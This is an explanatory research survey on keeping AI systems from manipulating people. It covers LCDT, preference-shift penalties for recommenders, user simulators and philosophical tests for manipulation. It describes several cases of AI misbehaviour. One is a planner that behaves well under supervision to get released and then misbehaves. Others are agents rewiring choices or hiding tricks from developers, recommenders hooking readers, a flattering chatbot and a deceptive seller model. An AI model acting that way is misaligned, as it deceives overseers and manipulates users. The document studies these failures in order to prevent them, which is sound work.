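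*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* objects to barring recommenders from changing any preferences, because users often consent to the change. Someone who asks a music app to help them get into jazz wants their taste to change, and an objective that protects all tastes would not reward the app for succeeding. Developers could leave musical taste out of the delicate state, but then the app could also gain by changing the tastes of people who never asked. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to protect as a complicated ethical decision. Their treatment of loyalty is open to question, because a person who opens an app compulsively also counts as loyal.

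*Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows some influence but limits its size and speed. It measures the distance between how a person's preferences would develop under the system and how they would develop under a baseline policy. The appropriate baseline depends on culture and on the person's stage of development, and in some settings it may be a policy that intervenes as little as possible. A path-specific agent also relies on a comparison with a default, but it ignores the difference instead of having to keep it small.

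Some developers want their systems to change people's preferences. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommender to lead users towards an item that the platform has chosen and that they have not yet shown interest in. The system recommends a series of intermediate items that the user is likely to accept, and training rewards the whole series for making the user more likely to accept the target. This can introduce people to genres they come to enjoy. But a path-specific objective that protected the user's tastes would remove the reward for making the target more acceptable, because that reward depends on changing what the user wants.

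## Planners that treat other people's choices as fixed

Path-specific objectives require designers to choose which parts of the world an agent must not benefit from changing. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a blunter rule in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). Even if an LCDT agent has an excellent model of how people respond to things, it compares its possible actions as if none of them would affect what anyone else decides.

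Shimi and Hubinger wanted to prevent deception but doubted that anyone could define it precisely enough to forbid it. They looked instead for a broader category that includes deception and is easier to describe. An agent that sees no way to influence people's decisions has no reason to deceive them.

Training an agent to ignore later rewards may not make it treat others' choices as fixed. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent that can press a button to gain 1 point now but lose 10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present should press it. But if the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does, pressing is a sign that the predecessor also pressed and that the agent is about to lose 10 points. It may therefore not press, just as an agent that cares about later rewards wouldn't. Xu and Hubinger called for a deliberately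 "dumb" decision theory that doesn't reason this way.

Causal decision theory comes close to treating other people's choices as fixed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes it as choosing the action with the best causal effect. An agent that follows it presses the button, because pressing can't change what its predecessor did. But the agent will still deceive people if the effects are good enough. LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, attempts to fix this.

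### The cut

An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram in which labels mark the decisions that agents make. It then does the following:

1. Find every path from its action to another agent's decision. Its own later decisions count as another agent's.
2. Cut the last arrow on each path, which is the one that enters the decision.
3. Replace the lost information with a prior, meaning how likely the agent was to take each action before it started deciding.
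4. Choose the action with the highest expected score in the altered diagram.

For an agent whose overseer decides whether to release it, the diagram changes like this:

| | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Before the cut | agent's action → overseer's decision → release → score |
| After the cut | prior over the agent's actions → overseer's decision → release → score |

An ordinary planner uses P(h | a), the probability that the human makes decision h if the agent takes action a. An LCDT planner uses the average Σ P(a′) P(h | a′) over all the actions a′ it might take, which is the same whichever action it is considering. It still accounts for effects of its action that don't pass through anyone's decision.

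One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems shows why deceiving an overseer looks useless to a planner that treats other people's choices as fixed. In the problem's smallest version, an agent takes a supervised test and, if it passes, is released without supervision. It can't tell which stage it is in. If it misbehaves in the test, it gets 1 point and the overseer stops it. If it behaves well, it gets 0 points and is released. After release, misbehaving earns 4 points and behaving well earns 0.

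If the agent misbehaves with probability m each time, its average score is

m + (1 − m) × 4m = 5m − 4m².

This is highest when m is 5/8, so an ordinary planner gains by behaving well some of the time to get past the overseer. An LCDT planner treats the overseer's decision as fixed. It expects its behavior in the test to make no difference and expects to gain 4 points by misbehaving after release, so it always misbehaves, and the overseer catches it in the test. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because developers can correct misbehavior they can see.

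### The cost in the news app

In the two-day news app, every click is a decision by the reader, so an LCDT planner cuts every causal path from its feeds to its score. If its prior makes the four plans equally likely, it expects 11.25 clicks from each plan, which is the average of what the four would actually get.

| Plan | Actual clicks | Path-specific score, with the reader's tastes held fixed | LCDT score |
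|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, then balanced | 12 | 12 | 11.25 |
| Balanced, then outrage | 11 | 11 | 11.25 |
| Outrage, then balanced | 7 | 11 | 11.25 |
| Outrage, then outrage | 15 | 10 | 11.25 |

A different prior would change the number, but the tie would remain. The planner has no incentive to hook the reader or to show her anything she wants. The path-specific planner does have an incentive to show her what she wants, because it still counts her response to today's headlines.

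The LCDT planner's indifference also doesn't make it cautious. If the outrage feed were very slightly cheaper to produce, the planner would show it on both days. Joe Collman, who raised several of the main objections when the proposal was discussed, made the general point that an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their decisions in return for a tiny gain elsewhere.

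Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that their agent could not even ask a person to open a door. It also can't learn from a human judge in the usual way. It answers correctly when a formula rates its answers, but has no incentive to do so when a person gives the same ratings. Koen Holtman thought LCDT would work best where a sensor supplies the reward and people are only bystanders. A warehouse robot of this kind could still move boxes, and would have much less incentive to trick the staff into helping.

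A weaker cut doesn't seem to help. Shimi and Hubinger considered letting the agent see its influence on the next decision along each path and cutting the path only after that decision. With this change, deception returned in their test problems.

### Planning without influence over its later self

The agent can't influence its own later decisions, so whether it can still plan depends on its prior about them, as Steven Byrnes worked out with Shimi. Suppose it is deciding whether to start building a paperclip factory. If its prior is that it will do nothing from tomorrow on, it won't begin, because half a factory is worthless. If it expects to keep building, laying the foundations today is worthwhile, because they contribute to the result without changing anyone's decision.

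Byrnes objected that an agent that expects to do nothing later won't gather information or think a problem through, while one that expects to keep acting can make long-term plans again. Shimi agreed the concern was fair and did not know where the prior should come from.

Farquhar and colleagues' agent instead assumes that its later self will keep following the policy it currently expects to follow, and this policy can respond to circumstances. The agent can therefore set up a situation today in order to act differently tomorrow, as long as the benefit doesn't pass through the delicate state.

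### Changing what a choice leads to

Collman also pointed out that an agent can get the result it wants without changing anyone's decision. If it expects someone to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. An LCDT app rewarded for subscriptions would see no gain in persuading a reader to subscribe, but it would see one in making the "cancel" button renew her subscription.

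Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, since it assumes that hiding it wouldn't affect what anyone does. Developers would then have a good chance of noticing it in training. Collman accepted this but worried that if developers keep correcting the tricks they notice, they may end up with an agent that uses only tricks they don't notice. Shimi agreed that this was a serious problem and said that LCDT was not meant to solve it.

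### What counts as an agent

All of LCDT's guarantees depend on correctly labeling which parts of the planner's model are agents. If the planner represents a person as a large collection of neurons, with no part labeled as an agent, it will cut no causal links and can manipulate her like any other mechanism.

This would be an easy mistake to make in the news app, because its human model is just a set of click rates, none of which is labeled as a decision. An LCDT planner that used those rates unchanged would behave like the ordinary planner and show outrage twice.

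Shimi and Hubinger suggest that large language models may already have a usable concept of an agent, because so much human writing depends on one. They also suggest training the system to copy people's habit of treating things as agents, since people tend to do this too often. Holtman noted that a learned model may lump people together with vases and conveyor belts in one variable, which designers would have to split. He thought that even imperfect labels would prevent some manipulation. This is plausible for a weak planner, but a strong one could find high-scoring plans that depend on influencing people the labels missed.

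### Beliefs that are false on purpose

Collman's most basic objection was that the altered diagram may not describe a possible world. Suppose an LCDT agent burns someone's kite. It can't expect this to change what the person does next, so it may be 99 percent sure the kite no longer exists and 80 percent sure the person is still flying it. Almost any action changes somebody's options a little, so contradictions like this would be common.

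Holtman did not think the contradictions would stop the agent from working. It would still calculate a score for every action, but in some of its predictions a person would be making the motions of flying a kite that wasn't there. He thought the right kind of error could be useful, because it removes dangerous incentives, but that it could also lead to strange or harmful actions. Collman gave the example of an agent that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes its future self will produce the same output anyway.

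Hubinger was willing to accept all this. The agent makes the false assumptions only while deciding, so it can still learn from an accurate model of the world. It also wouldn't choose to replace LCDT with something better, because it sees no benefit in changing its own later decisions. If it deleted itself, it would do so in training, where developers could see it and make changes. In his view, LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent misbehaves after release only if it also misbehaves in training, and making it behave well is a separate task.

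### Imitating a trusted process

Shimi and Hubinger's main answer to the loss of usefulness is to have the agent imitate something, preferably HCH, an idea of Paul Christiano's. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody could run this process in full, but an AI system might predict its answers.

An LCDT agent can do this because its score depends on how well its own action matches the prediction:

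agent's action → match ← HCH's answer

No causal path runs from the agent's action through anyone's decision, so LCDT has no links to cut. If HCH would give one answer with probability ¾ and another with probability ¼, the agent gives the more likely one. An ordinary causal planner that could alter its internal model of HCH might simplify that model to make it easier to match. An LCDT agent has no incentive to do this.

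In the news app, the agent could choose the feed that a good editor would choose. This restores a reason to prefer the balanced feed, but only if the editor prefers it.

Critics argued that imitation moves the problem into whatever the agent imitates. They were mostly responding to *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, 2021), which used LCDT as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a plan can't reliably achieve distant results unless something has reasoned about those results. John Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to add that if the imitator doesn't do this reasoning for its own ends, HCH must, which makes HCH the part that is either dangerous or not capable enough. A commenter called dxu argued that a faithful imitation of a deceptive process will be deceptive, and that an imitation too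 crude to copy the deception will probably be too crude to copy the useful reasoning.

Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process produces deception, and said that developers should imitate one that isn't deceptive. LCDT is supposed to keep the imitator from adding deception of its own. The reply is reasonable, but developers still have to find a process that is both trustworthy and capable. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but not capable enough for the most important tasks, while Shimi was less sure that it would be free of deception.

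Yudkowsky also worried about copying errors. He expected imitations of people to be imperfect for many years, and dangerous if developers relied on them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like a person in training is not safe to scale up in this way. His plan required a model whose actual objective is to imitate, and he proposed checking this with tools that inspect the model's internal workings.

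LCDT might also prevent an agent from imitating HCH well. Collman argued that an accurate simulation of HCH would contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would assume that its adjustments to the simulation could not affect those parts, so it would adjust the simulation badly. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought the agent would try to simulate HCH without creating agents inside itself, which could be safer but might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman concluded that LCDT removes the incentives it targets, but he expected the resulting agent to be too broken to be useful.

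No one appears to have implemented LCDT. Shimi and Hubinger mentioned building it on a learned world model as a possible next step, and that model would need reliable labels for agents. A few months after the proposal, Hubinger called LCDT a proof of concept and doubted that the final solution would look much like it, because defining an agent adds so much complexity.

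## Penalties on the preference shifts a system induces

An LCDT planner ignores its influence on people's choices when it plans. A planner could instead be penalized for the preference shifts it expects to cause. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by a team from Berkeley and MIT, describes how to apply such a penalty to a recommender system.

### Predicting how preferences will move

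The team represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and each item as another list of numbers xₜ. The user's engagement with an item is the product uₜ · xₜ, which is high when the item matches her preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices:

1. Developers collect records of past *slates*, meaning the lists of items that users saw, and of the item each user chose from each slate.
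2. A neural network takes in a user's history and puts out a probability distribution over her next preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns these preferences into a prediction of what she will choose from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices.
3. To test a new recommender, developers let it pick a slate, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. The average of many such runs is a forecast of how preferences would develop, made before any real user has met the new recommender.

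The method assumes the choice model instead of learning it. It assumes that the chance a user picks an item rises exponentially with her engagement. Without some such assumption, it would be very hard to tell a change in people's preferences from a change in how those preferences turn into clicks. Even with it, different preferences can predict the same choices.

Existing users are harder to model because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. The team therefore trained one more network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The penalty relies on this second prediction. No platform can check it directly, because a platform can't observe the same user over the same period with a different feed. In simulation, where the team could check it, the prediction was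 somewhat less accurate than the forecasts of future preferences.

### Safe shifts

The team doesn't try to define a bad preference shift. They list a few *safe shifts* that they mostly trust, and penalize departures from them. One is no shift at all, so that the user keeps her initial preferences u₀. The other is the *natural preference shift*, which ideally means how her preferences would develop if she could see and understand everything on offer and choose freely. The team approximates this by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. (Whether either standard tracks what is morally acceptable is a separate question.)

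Let rₜ(u) be the engagement with whatever the user chooses at time t, as scored by preferences u. The distance between the preferences she develops and the safe ones is

D = Σ E[rₜ(uₜ) − rₜ(uₜ^safe)].

This is the engagement that the recommender gets only because it has changed her. The training objective subtracts a distance for each kind of safe shift:

Σ E[rₜ(uₜ)] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(random).

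The term rₜ(uₜ) now appears three times. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1, we can collect these terms and divide by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective becomes

Σ E[rₜ(uₜ) + v rₜ(u₀) + w rₜ(uₜ^random)],

where v = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and w = ν₂ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂). So the recommender earns points for the engagement of the user as she is, and further points for how much her initial self and her "natural" self would have liked the same items.

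The last two terms are path-specific scores. The first is the ordinary objective, which the recommender can still increase by changing people, so developers have to choose weights large enough to outweigh that gain.

### The penalty in the news app

Suppose the news app uses only the initial preferences, with weight v.

| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks by initial tastes | Score if v = 1 | Score if v = 2 |
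|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, then balanced | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Balanced, then outrage | 11 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Outrage, then balanced | 7 | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| Outrage, then outrage | 15 | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Showing outrage twice earns 15 + 10v and showing balance twice earns 12 + 12v, so v must exceed 1.5 to stop the planner from hooking the reader. The developers can work out this threshold only if they know how many clicks hooking gains and how much a mixed reader dislikes outrage.

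Adding the random recommender as a baseline makes things worse here. Random feeds get half the readers hooked, so showing outrage twice again scores 12.5 on this baseline, while showing balance twice scores only 10. If this term has a weight of 1, v must exceed 2.75. Random feeds are a poor proxy for how preferences would develop naturally when some of the content is habit-forming.

The distance also doesn't measure how much a person has changed. Showing outrage and then balance hooks the reader, but D is 7 − 11 = −4 because the hooked reader likes the second day's feed less than her old self would have. The penalty therefore raises the score. D also covers only the items that users choose from the recommender's slates. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) studies a recommender that never suggests harmful content but can still make users more likely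 to consume it by shifting their interests. A distance based on the recommended items could miss that shift.

Scoring a system by people's initial preferences can even reward it for influencing them. In a follow-up paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his initial preferences does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. The penalized objective would partly correct for this, because it also counts his later unhappiness.

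Carroll and colleagues also considered replacing the penalty with a rule that preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the best policy under this rule was to do nothing.

### Results with simulated users

The Berkeley and MIT team needed to know users' true preferences to test the method, so they simulated the users. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected their feeds to satisfy, a rule the team adapted from an economic theory. Their choices were more predictable near 80 degrees than at the start, and most predictable near 270. Predictable users engaged more, so a recommender that planned ahead could increase engagement by moving users to 270. With random slates, most users drifted toward 80.

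In the first experiment, recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, so errors in a learned model could not affect the results. The penalized versions weighted all three terms of the objective equally.

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
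| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Without a penalty, the myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less.

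The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the combined score, so a high value mostly shows that training worked. The team's plots of users' preferences are better evidence of safety. Under the penalized long-horizon recommender, preferences stayed visibly closer to the initial and natural ones. The team deliberately built a world that rewards manipulation, and acknowledges that not every platform will do so.

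A real platform would have to train on a learned model of its users. For the second experiment, the team generated 10,000 simulated user records of 10 choices each and used 7,500 of them to train the model. The long-horizon recommenders then trained against this model. The table compares their true scores with the scores the model predicted.

| Measure | No penalty, true | No penalty, predicted | Penalized, true | Penalized, predicted |
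|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Scored by initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Scored by natural preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Combined | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well as before, with a true combined score of 15.52. The model also correctly rated the penalized recommender far above the unpenalized one, but its estimate of 7.17 for the unpenalized one was more than twice the true figure.

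Nearly all of this error is in the row for natural preferences. The model predicted engagement almost perfectly, but its estimates of what users would have wanted under random slates were badly wrong. Developers who checked such a model against incoming clicks might not notice the error, because clicks don't reveal the preferences people would otherwise have had.

### Searching the model that sets the penalty

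The learned model supplies both the predicted gain from changing people's preferences and the penalty for doing so. An optimizer selects plans with high predicted scores, and a plan can score high because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

A single wrong number can disable the penalty in the news app. A mixed reader actually gives the outrage feed 5 clicks. The table shows what happens if the model overestimates that number and gets everything else right.

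| Predicted clicks from a mixed reader for outrage | Predicted score of outrage twice | Weight needed for balance twice to win |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 15 + 10v | More than 1.5 |
| 5.5 | 15.5 + 11v | More than 3.5 |
| 5.9 | 15.9 + 11.8v | More than 19.5 |
| 6 | 16 + 12v | No weight is enough |

Balance twice still scores 12 + 12v. In the last row, the model predicts that the reader's initial self likes the two feeds equally, so the penalty term no longer favors balance, and hooking her scores higher because it brings extra clicks.

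An error of a whole click can be rare and still mislead an optimizer with many options, because one such error is enough. Suppose the app can choose among 1,000 outrage feeds, all of which hook readers and would actually get 5 clicks from a mixed reader. If the model's estimates are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a click, it will predict more than 6 clicks for about 23 of the feeds. A heavier penalty only increases the predicted lead of those feeds over balance. The model could still pass an ordinary accuracy test, because the test averages over all the feeds, while the planner picks from those 23.

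The team's results show a mild form of this. The learned model predicted more engagement for the unpenalized recommender trained on the model than for the one trained on the simulated users, 6.49 against 5.58. Its actual engagement was lower, 6.40 against 7.49. The two penalized recommenders show the same reversal in their combined scores, though the differences are small.

Exploitation did little damage to the penalized recommender, but the experiment offered few opportunities for it. The recommender could choose from only six kinds of slate, and half the records came from a recommender that showed random slates 80 percent of the time, so the model had plenty of data on conditions close to the natural baseline. A commercial platform has far more options, and most of its records probably come from recommenders that were trying to increase engagement.

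### Evidence from other user models

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem at a much larger scale at Alibaba. In *Virtual-Taobao*, they built simulated customers from hundreds of millions of records from Taobao, the company's online marketplace, and trained a search engine to sell to them. They found that a powerful learning algorithm could do well with the simulated customers but badly with real ones.

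Shi and colleagues addressed this by reducing the reward for actions whose numerical size exceeded that of most past actions. In live tests, the search engine trained this way consistently produced more sales than one trained without the reduction. This kind of penalty keeps the optimizer among actions the model has data on, and developers could combine it with a penalty on preference shifts. But they point out that a policy that stays close to the old one can't improve on it much.

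Errors can also build up over a long interaction. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far a policy's score with simulated users can differ from its score with real ones. If δᵢ is the simulator's error at turn i, H the number of turns and R the largest possible reward per turn, the gap is at most

R × [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_(H−1)].

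Early errors matter more because they affect everything that follows. If the error is the same at every turn, the limit is 55Rδ for 10 turns and 210Rδ for 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. This is a worst case, and the actual gap may be much smaller. However, the δs are the errors on conversations this particular policy leads to. A simulator that was accurate for earlier policies may be much less accurate for a new one that steers users somewhere unfamiliar.

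Chatbot developers increasingly use language models as simulated users, and these simulators tend to err in one direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative, seldom showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback. Such errors are dangerous for a penalty on preference shifts, because if a simulated reader is pleased with everything, the reader's initial tastes no longer count against anything. The same problem arises with the mixed reader who supposedly gives outrage 6 clicks.

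Training a user simulator on real conversations can improve the assistants trained against it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained against a language model that was only prompted to play a user beat the original assistant 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. One trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1 percent of the time. In automated tests, using a larger version of the simulator trained on real messages improved the resulting assistant further, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

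*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a simulator built from human conversations, though it tested the resulting agents on other simulated users. These results are encouraging for learned user models in general, but they concern how well an assistant serves people during a conversation. A model could predict that accurately without being able to predict how people's preferences would have developed without the assistant.

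### Penalizing false beliefs

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a related penalty on a language model. The model played a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house, and another language model played the buyer. The seller was penalized for *belief misalignment*, which is how much further the buyer's beliefs about the house are from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start. A language model estimated these beliefs from the dialogue.

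| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before the training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning left the buyer with far fewer false beliefs, but the seller earned about a quarter less reward than the instruction-tuned version. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this loss significant, and the scores varied widely between conversations. Imitation reduced the buyer's false beliefs less, but it didn't lower the seller's reward.

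Truth is a much easier baseline than natural preferences, because the experimenters know whether the house has a garage. But the penalty still depends on a model's estimate of what the buyer believes, so a seller could escape it by misleading the buyer in ways the estimate misses. Belief misalignment correlated fairly well (0.79) with 20 people's ratings of how deceptive a set of dialogues was. However, the reported ratings are for dialogues from models that had not been trained against the measure, and such training would expose what it misses.

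### Checking a recommender without training on the check

Developers could also keep the user model out of training and use it only to inspect finished recommenders. The Berkeley and MIT team suggests using it to forecast a recommender's effects before release and investigating any large departure from the safe shifts. Because the recommender would not have adapted to the model's mistakes, a good result would be stronger evidence. Much of that advantage would disappear if developers kept adjusting the recommender until it passed.

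A forecast made before release can also go out of date, because many recommenders keep learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a real platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's behavior during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. A simulation with a fixed recommender would have missed this effect.

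## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

A penalty on preference shifts treats a teacher and a propagandist alike if they change people by the same amount. The other restrictions on influence have the same problem, because designers have to decide which changes in a person should earn credit. To do this well, they need a way to tell manipulation from teaching, treatment and honest argument using things a machine can measure.

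Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks for checkable features of AI systems and discusses incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Developers could also measure how far a person has moved from a baseline, or ask whether she endorses the change.

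### What each test would measure

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, define influence by comparison with a baseline. Let θₜ be a person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system with policy π influences her if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the system does nothing).

A machine would estimate both sides and measure the distance between them. This detects every kind of influence, so a good lesson and a successful lie can score the same. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a news app, since it could mean showing stories at random or in order of publication, or the reader using a competitor's app or no app at all.

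Another approach is to ask why the system acted as it did. Developers can check whether it has a control incentive over the person's state, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system may never learn to exploit such an incentive. They therefore also consider *intent*, which they define as planning that accounts for how a behavior affects some objective. One test for intent is to change whether the influence succeeds and see whether the system adapts, an idea from Kenton and colleagues' work on agents.

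Intent alone doesn't make influence objectionable. A program that orders mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe. But influence can be objectionable even when nobody intends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps those that increase sales. It could easily settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The philosopher Michael Klenk would count this as manipulation if the process selects designs without regard to whether they show people good reasons to act.

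In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is hidden influence. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If your friends put martinis in front of you, they are tempting you, but you know what they are doing and can resist. Suppose instead that other friends know you worry about your weight, and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. If you then decide not to drink, they have manipulated you, even though your decision was better by your own standards.

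To measure covertness, developers could ask users whether and how they think a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that users may misunderstand the system, or may say yes because the question suggests it. A more direct test would be to tell some users what the system is doing and see whether the effect disappears. However, plenty of manipulation is open, including the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips.

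The idea that manipulation *bypasses reason* is harder to make precise. If bypassing reason means avoiding deliberation altogether, the definition covers subliminal messages, as popularly described, but hardly any everyday manipulation. If it includes every influence that isn't an argument, the definition also covers dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. One could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but would then have to say which ones, which is close to the original question.

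Moti Gorin, another philosopher, suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This is easier to test, because developers could vary the quality of a system's arguments and measure how much its persuasiveness changes. If false claims persuade people as well as true ones, the influence isn't tracking reasons very well.

A test for harm would compare how a person fares with how she would have fared if the system had not acted. Its main weakness is that manipulation for someone's own good can still seem wrong. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by Susser and colleagues, argues that the harm to people's autonomy is deeper than their economic losses. A test that measures health or income would miss the harm to autonomy.

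The last option is to ask the person. A platform could ask how much time she wants to spend on it next month, and ask afterward whether she approves of how she has changed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) observes that most studies of AI persuasion measure how far attitudes move without asking people whether they regard the outreach as legitimate.

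A person's answers may also conflict. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget this and order some. She may have changed her mind. But in another version, the assistant has learned that Alice is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about health than when it encourages her to eat well, and she ends up truly satisfied. The assistant has then partly caused her later approval. A better-informed Alice might judge more fairly, but she doesn't exist, so the system would have to use its human model to predict what she would say.

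### Five cases

The following cases show how much the tests disagree:

- **Teacher.** An enthusiastic teacher gives a bored pupil a lasting taste for mathematics. He knows what she is trying to do, and beforehand he would rather have played football.
- **Therapist.** A therapist treats a patient who has asked for help with an addiction.
- **News.** A newspaper truthfully reports that a candidate took bribes, and a reader who wants to be well informed changes her vote. The editors weren't trying to change votes.
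- **Flattery.** A chatbot trained on user ratings praises a poem by a user who had asked for blunt criticism. She doesn't believe the praise, but she enjoys it and gives a high rating.
- **Feed.** A man's prejudice against immigrants would have faded as he got to know his new neighbors. His feed picks the stories he is most likely to click each day, and keeps showing him true reports of crimes by immigrants. He doesn't notice the pattern, and the prejudice stays.

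Most people would probably accept what the teacher, the therapist and the newspaper do, and object at least mildly to the flattery and the feed. The table shows what each test would allow and what it would flag as manipulation.

| Test | Teacher | Therapist | News | Flattery | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from where the person started | Flag | Flag | Flag | Allow | Allow |
| Distance from how the person would have developed | Flag | Flag | Flag | Allow | Flag |
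| Intent to change the person's mind or behavior | Flag | Flag | Allow | Flag | Allow |
| Covertness | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Flag |
| Bypassing reason | Unclear | Unclear | Allow | Flag | Unclear |
| Harm to the person | Allow | Allow | Allow | Unclear | Unclear |
| Earlier self objects | Flag | Allow | Allow | Flag | Allow |
| Later self objects | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
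| Better-informed self objects | Allow | Allow | Allow | Flag | Flag |

Measuring how far people have moved from where they started gives the wrong answer in every case. The teacher, the therapist and the newspaper all change someone, while the flattered poet keeps her beliefs and the man with the feed keeps his prejudice. Measuring from how people would otherwise have developed fixes only the answer for the feed. Asking people afterward would turn up no objections, because the man still likes his feed and the poet gave the chatbot a high rating.

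The covertness test misses only the flattery. The harm test has trouble with the feed because the prejudice mostly harms the man's neighbors rather than the man himself.

Asking what a person's better-informed self would say gives the expected answer every time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because we filled in that row by imagining what a sensible person would say if she knew the facts. A machine would need a model of that person, and someone would have to decide which facts she should know and what counts as sensible.

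One could combine several tests for manipulation. Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as influence that is covert and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which proposes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, uses a looser definition, under which manipulation must exploit such weaknesses and is often covert. Shlomo Cohen, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, thinks no set of conditions can define manipulation, because it is a matter of degree and depends on a cluster of features. Developers could combine these features into a score, though a system trained against that score might learn to evade it.

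### One set of numbers, two verdicts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that the difficulty would remain even if developers knew exactly what people wanted and how those wants would change. In their model, each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can score differently under different states of mind. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

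Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, he would score being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believed them, he would score it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for n days scores

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

so a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three days ahead.

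Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for deterministic settings in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that adds up current ratings will have an incentive to change her once it plans far enough ahead. Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide the harm that influence does later. Clickbait, for example, gets more engagement today but erodes users' trust over time, and only a system that looks ahead will account for that loss. They note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

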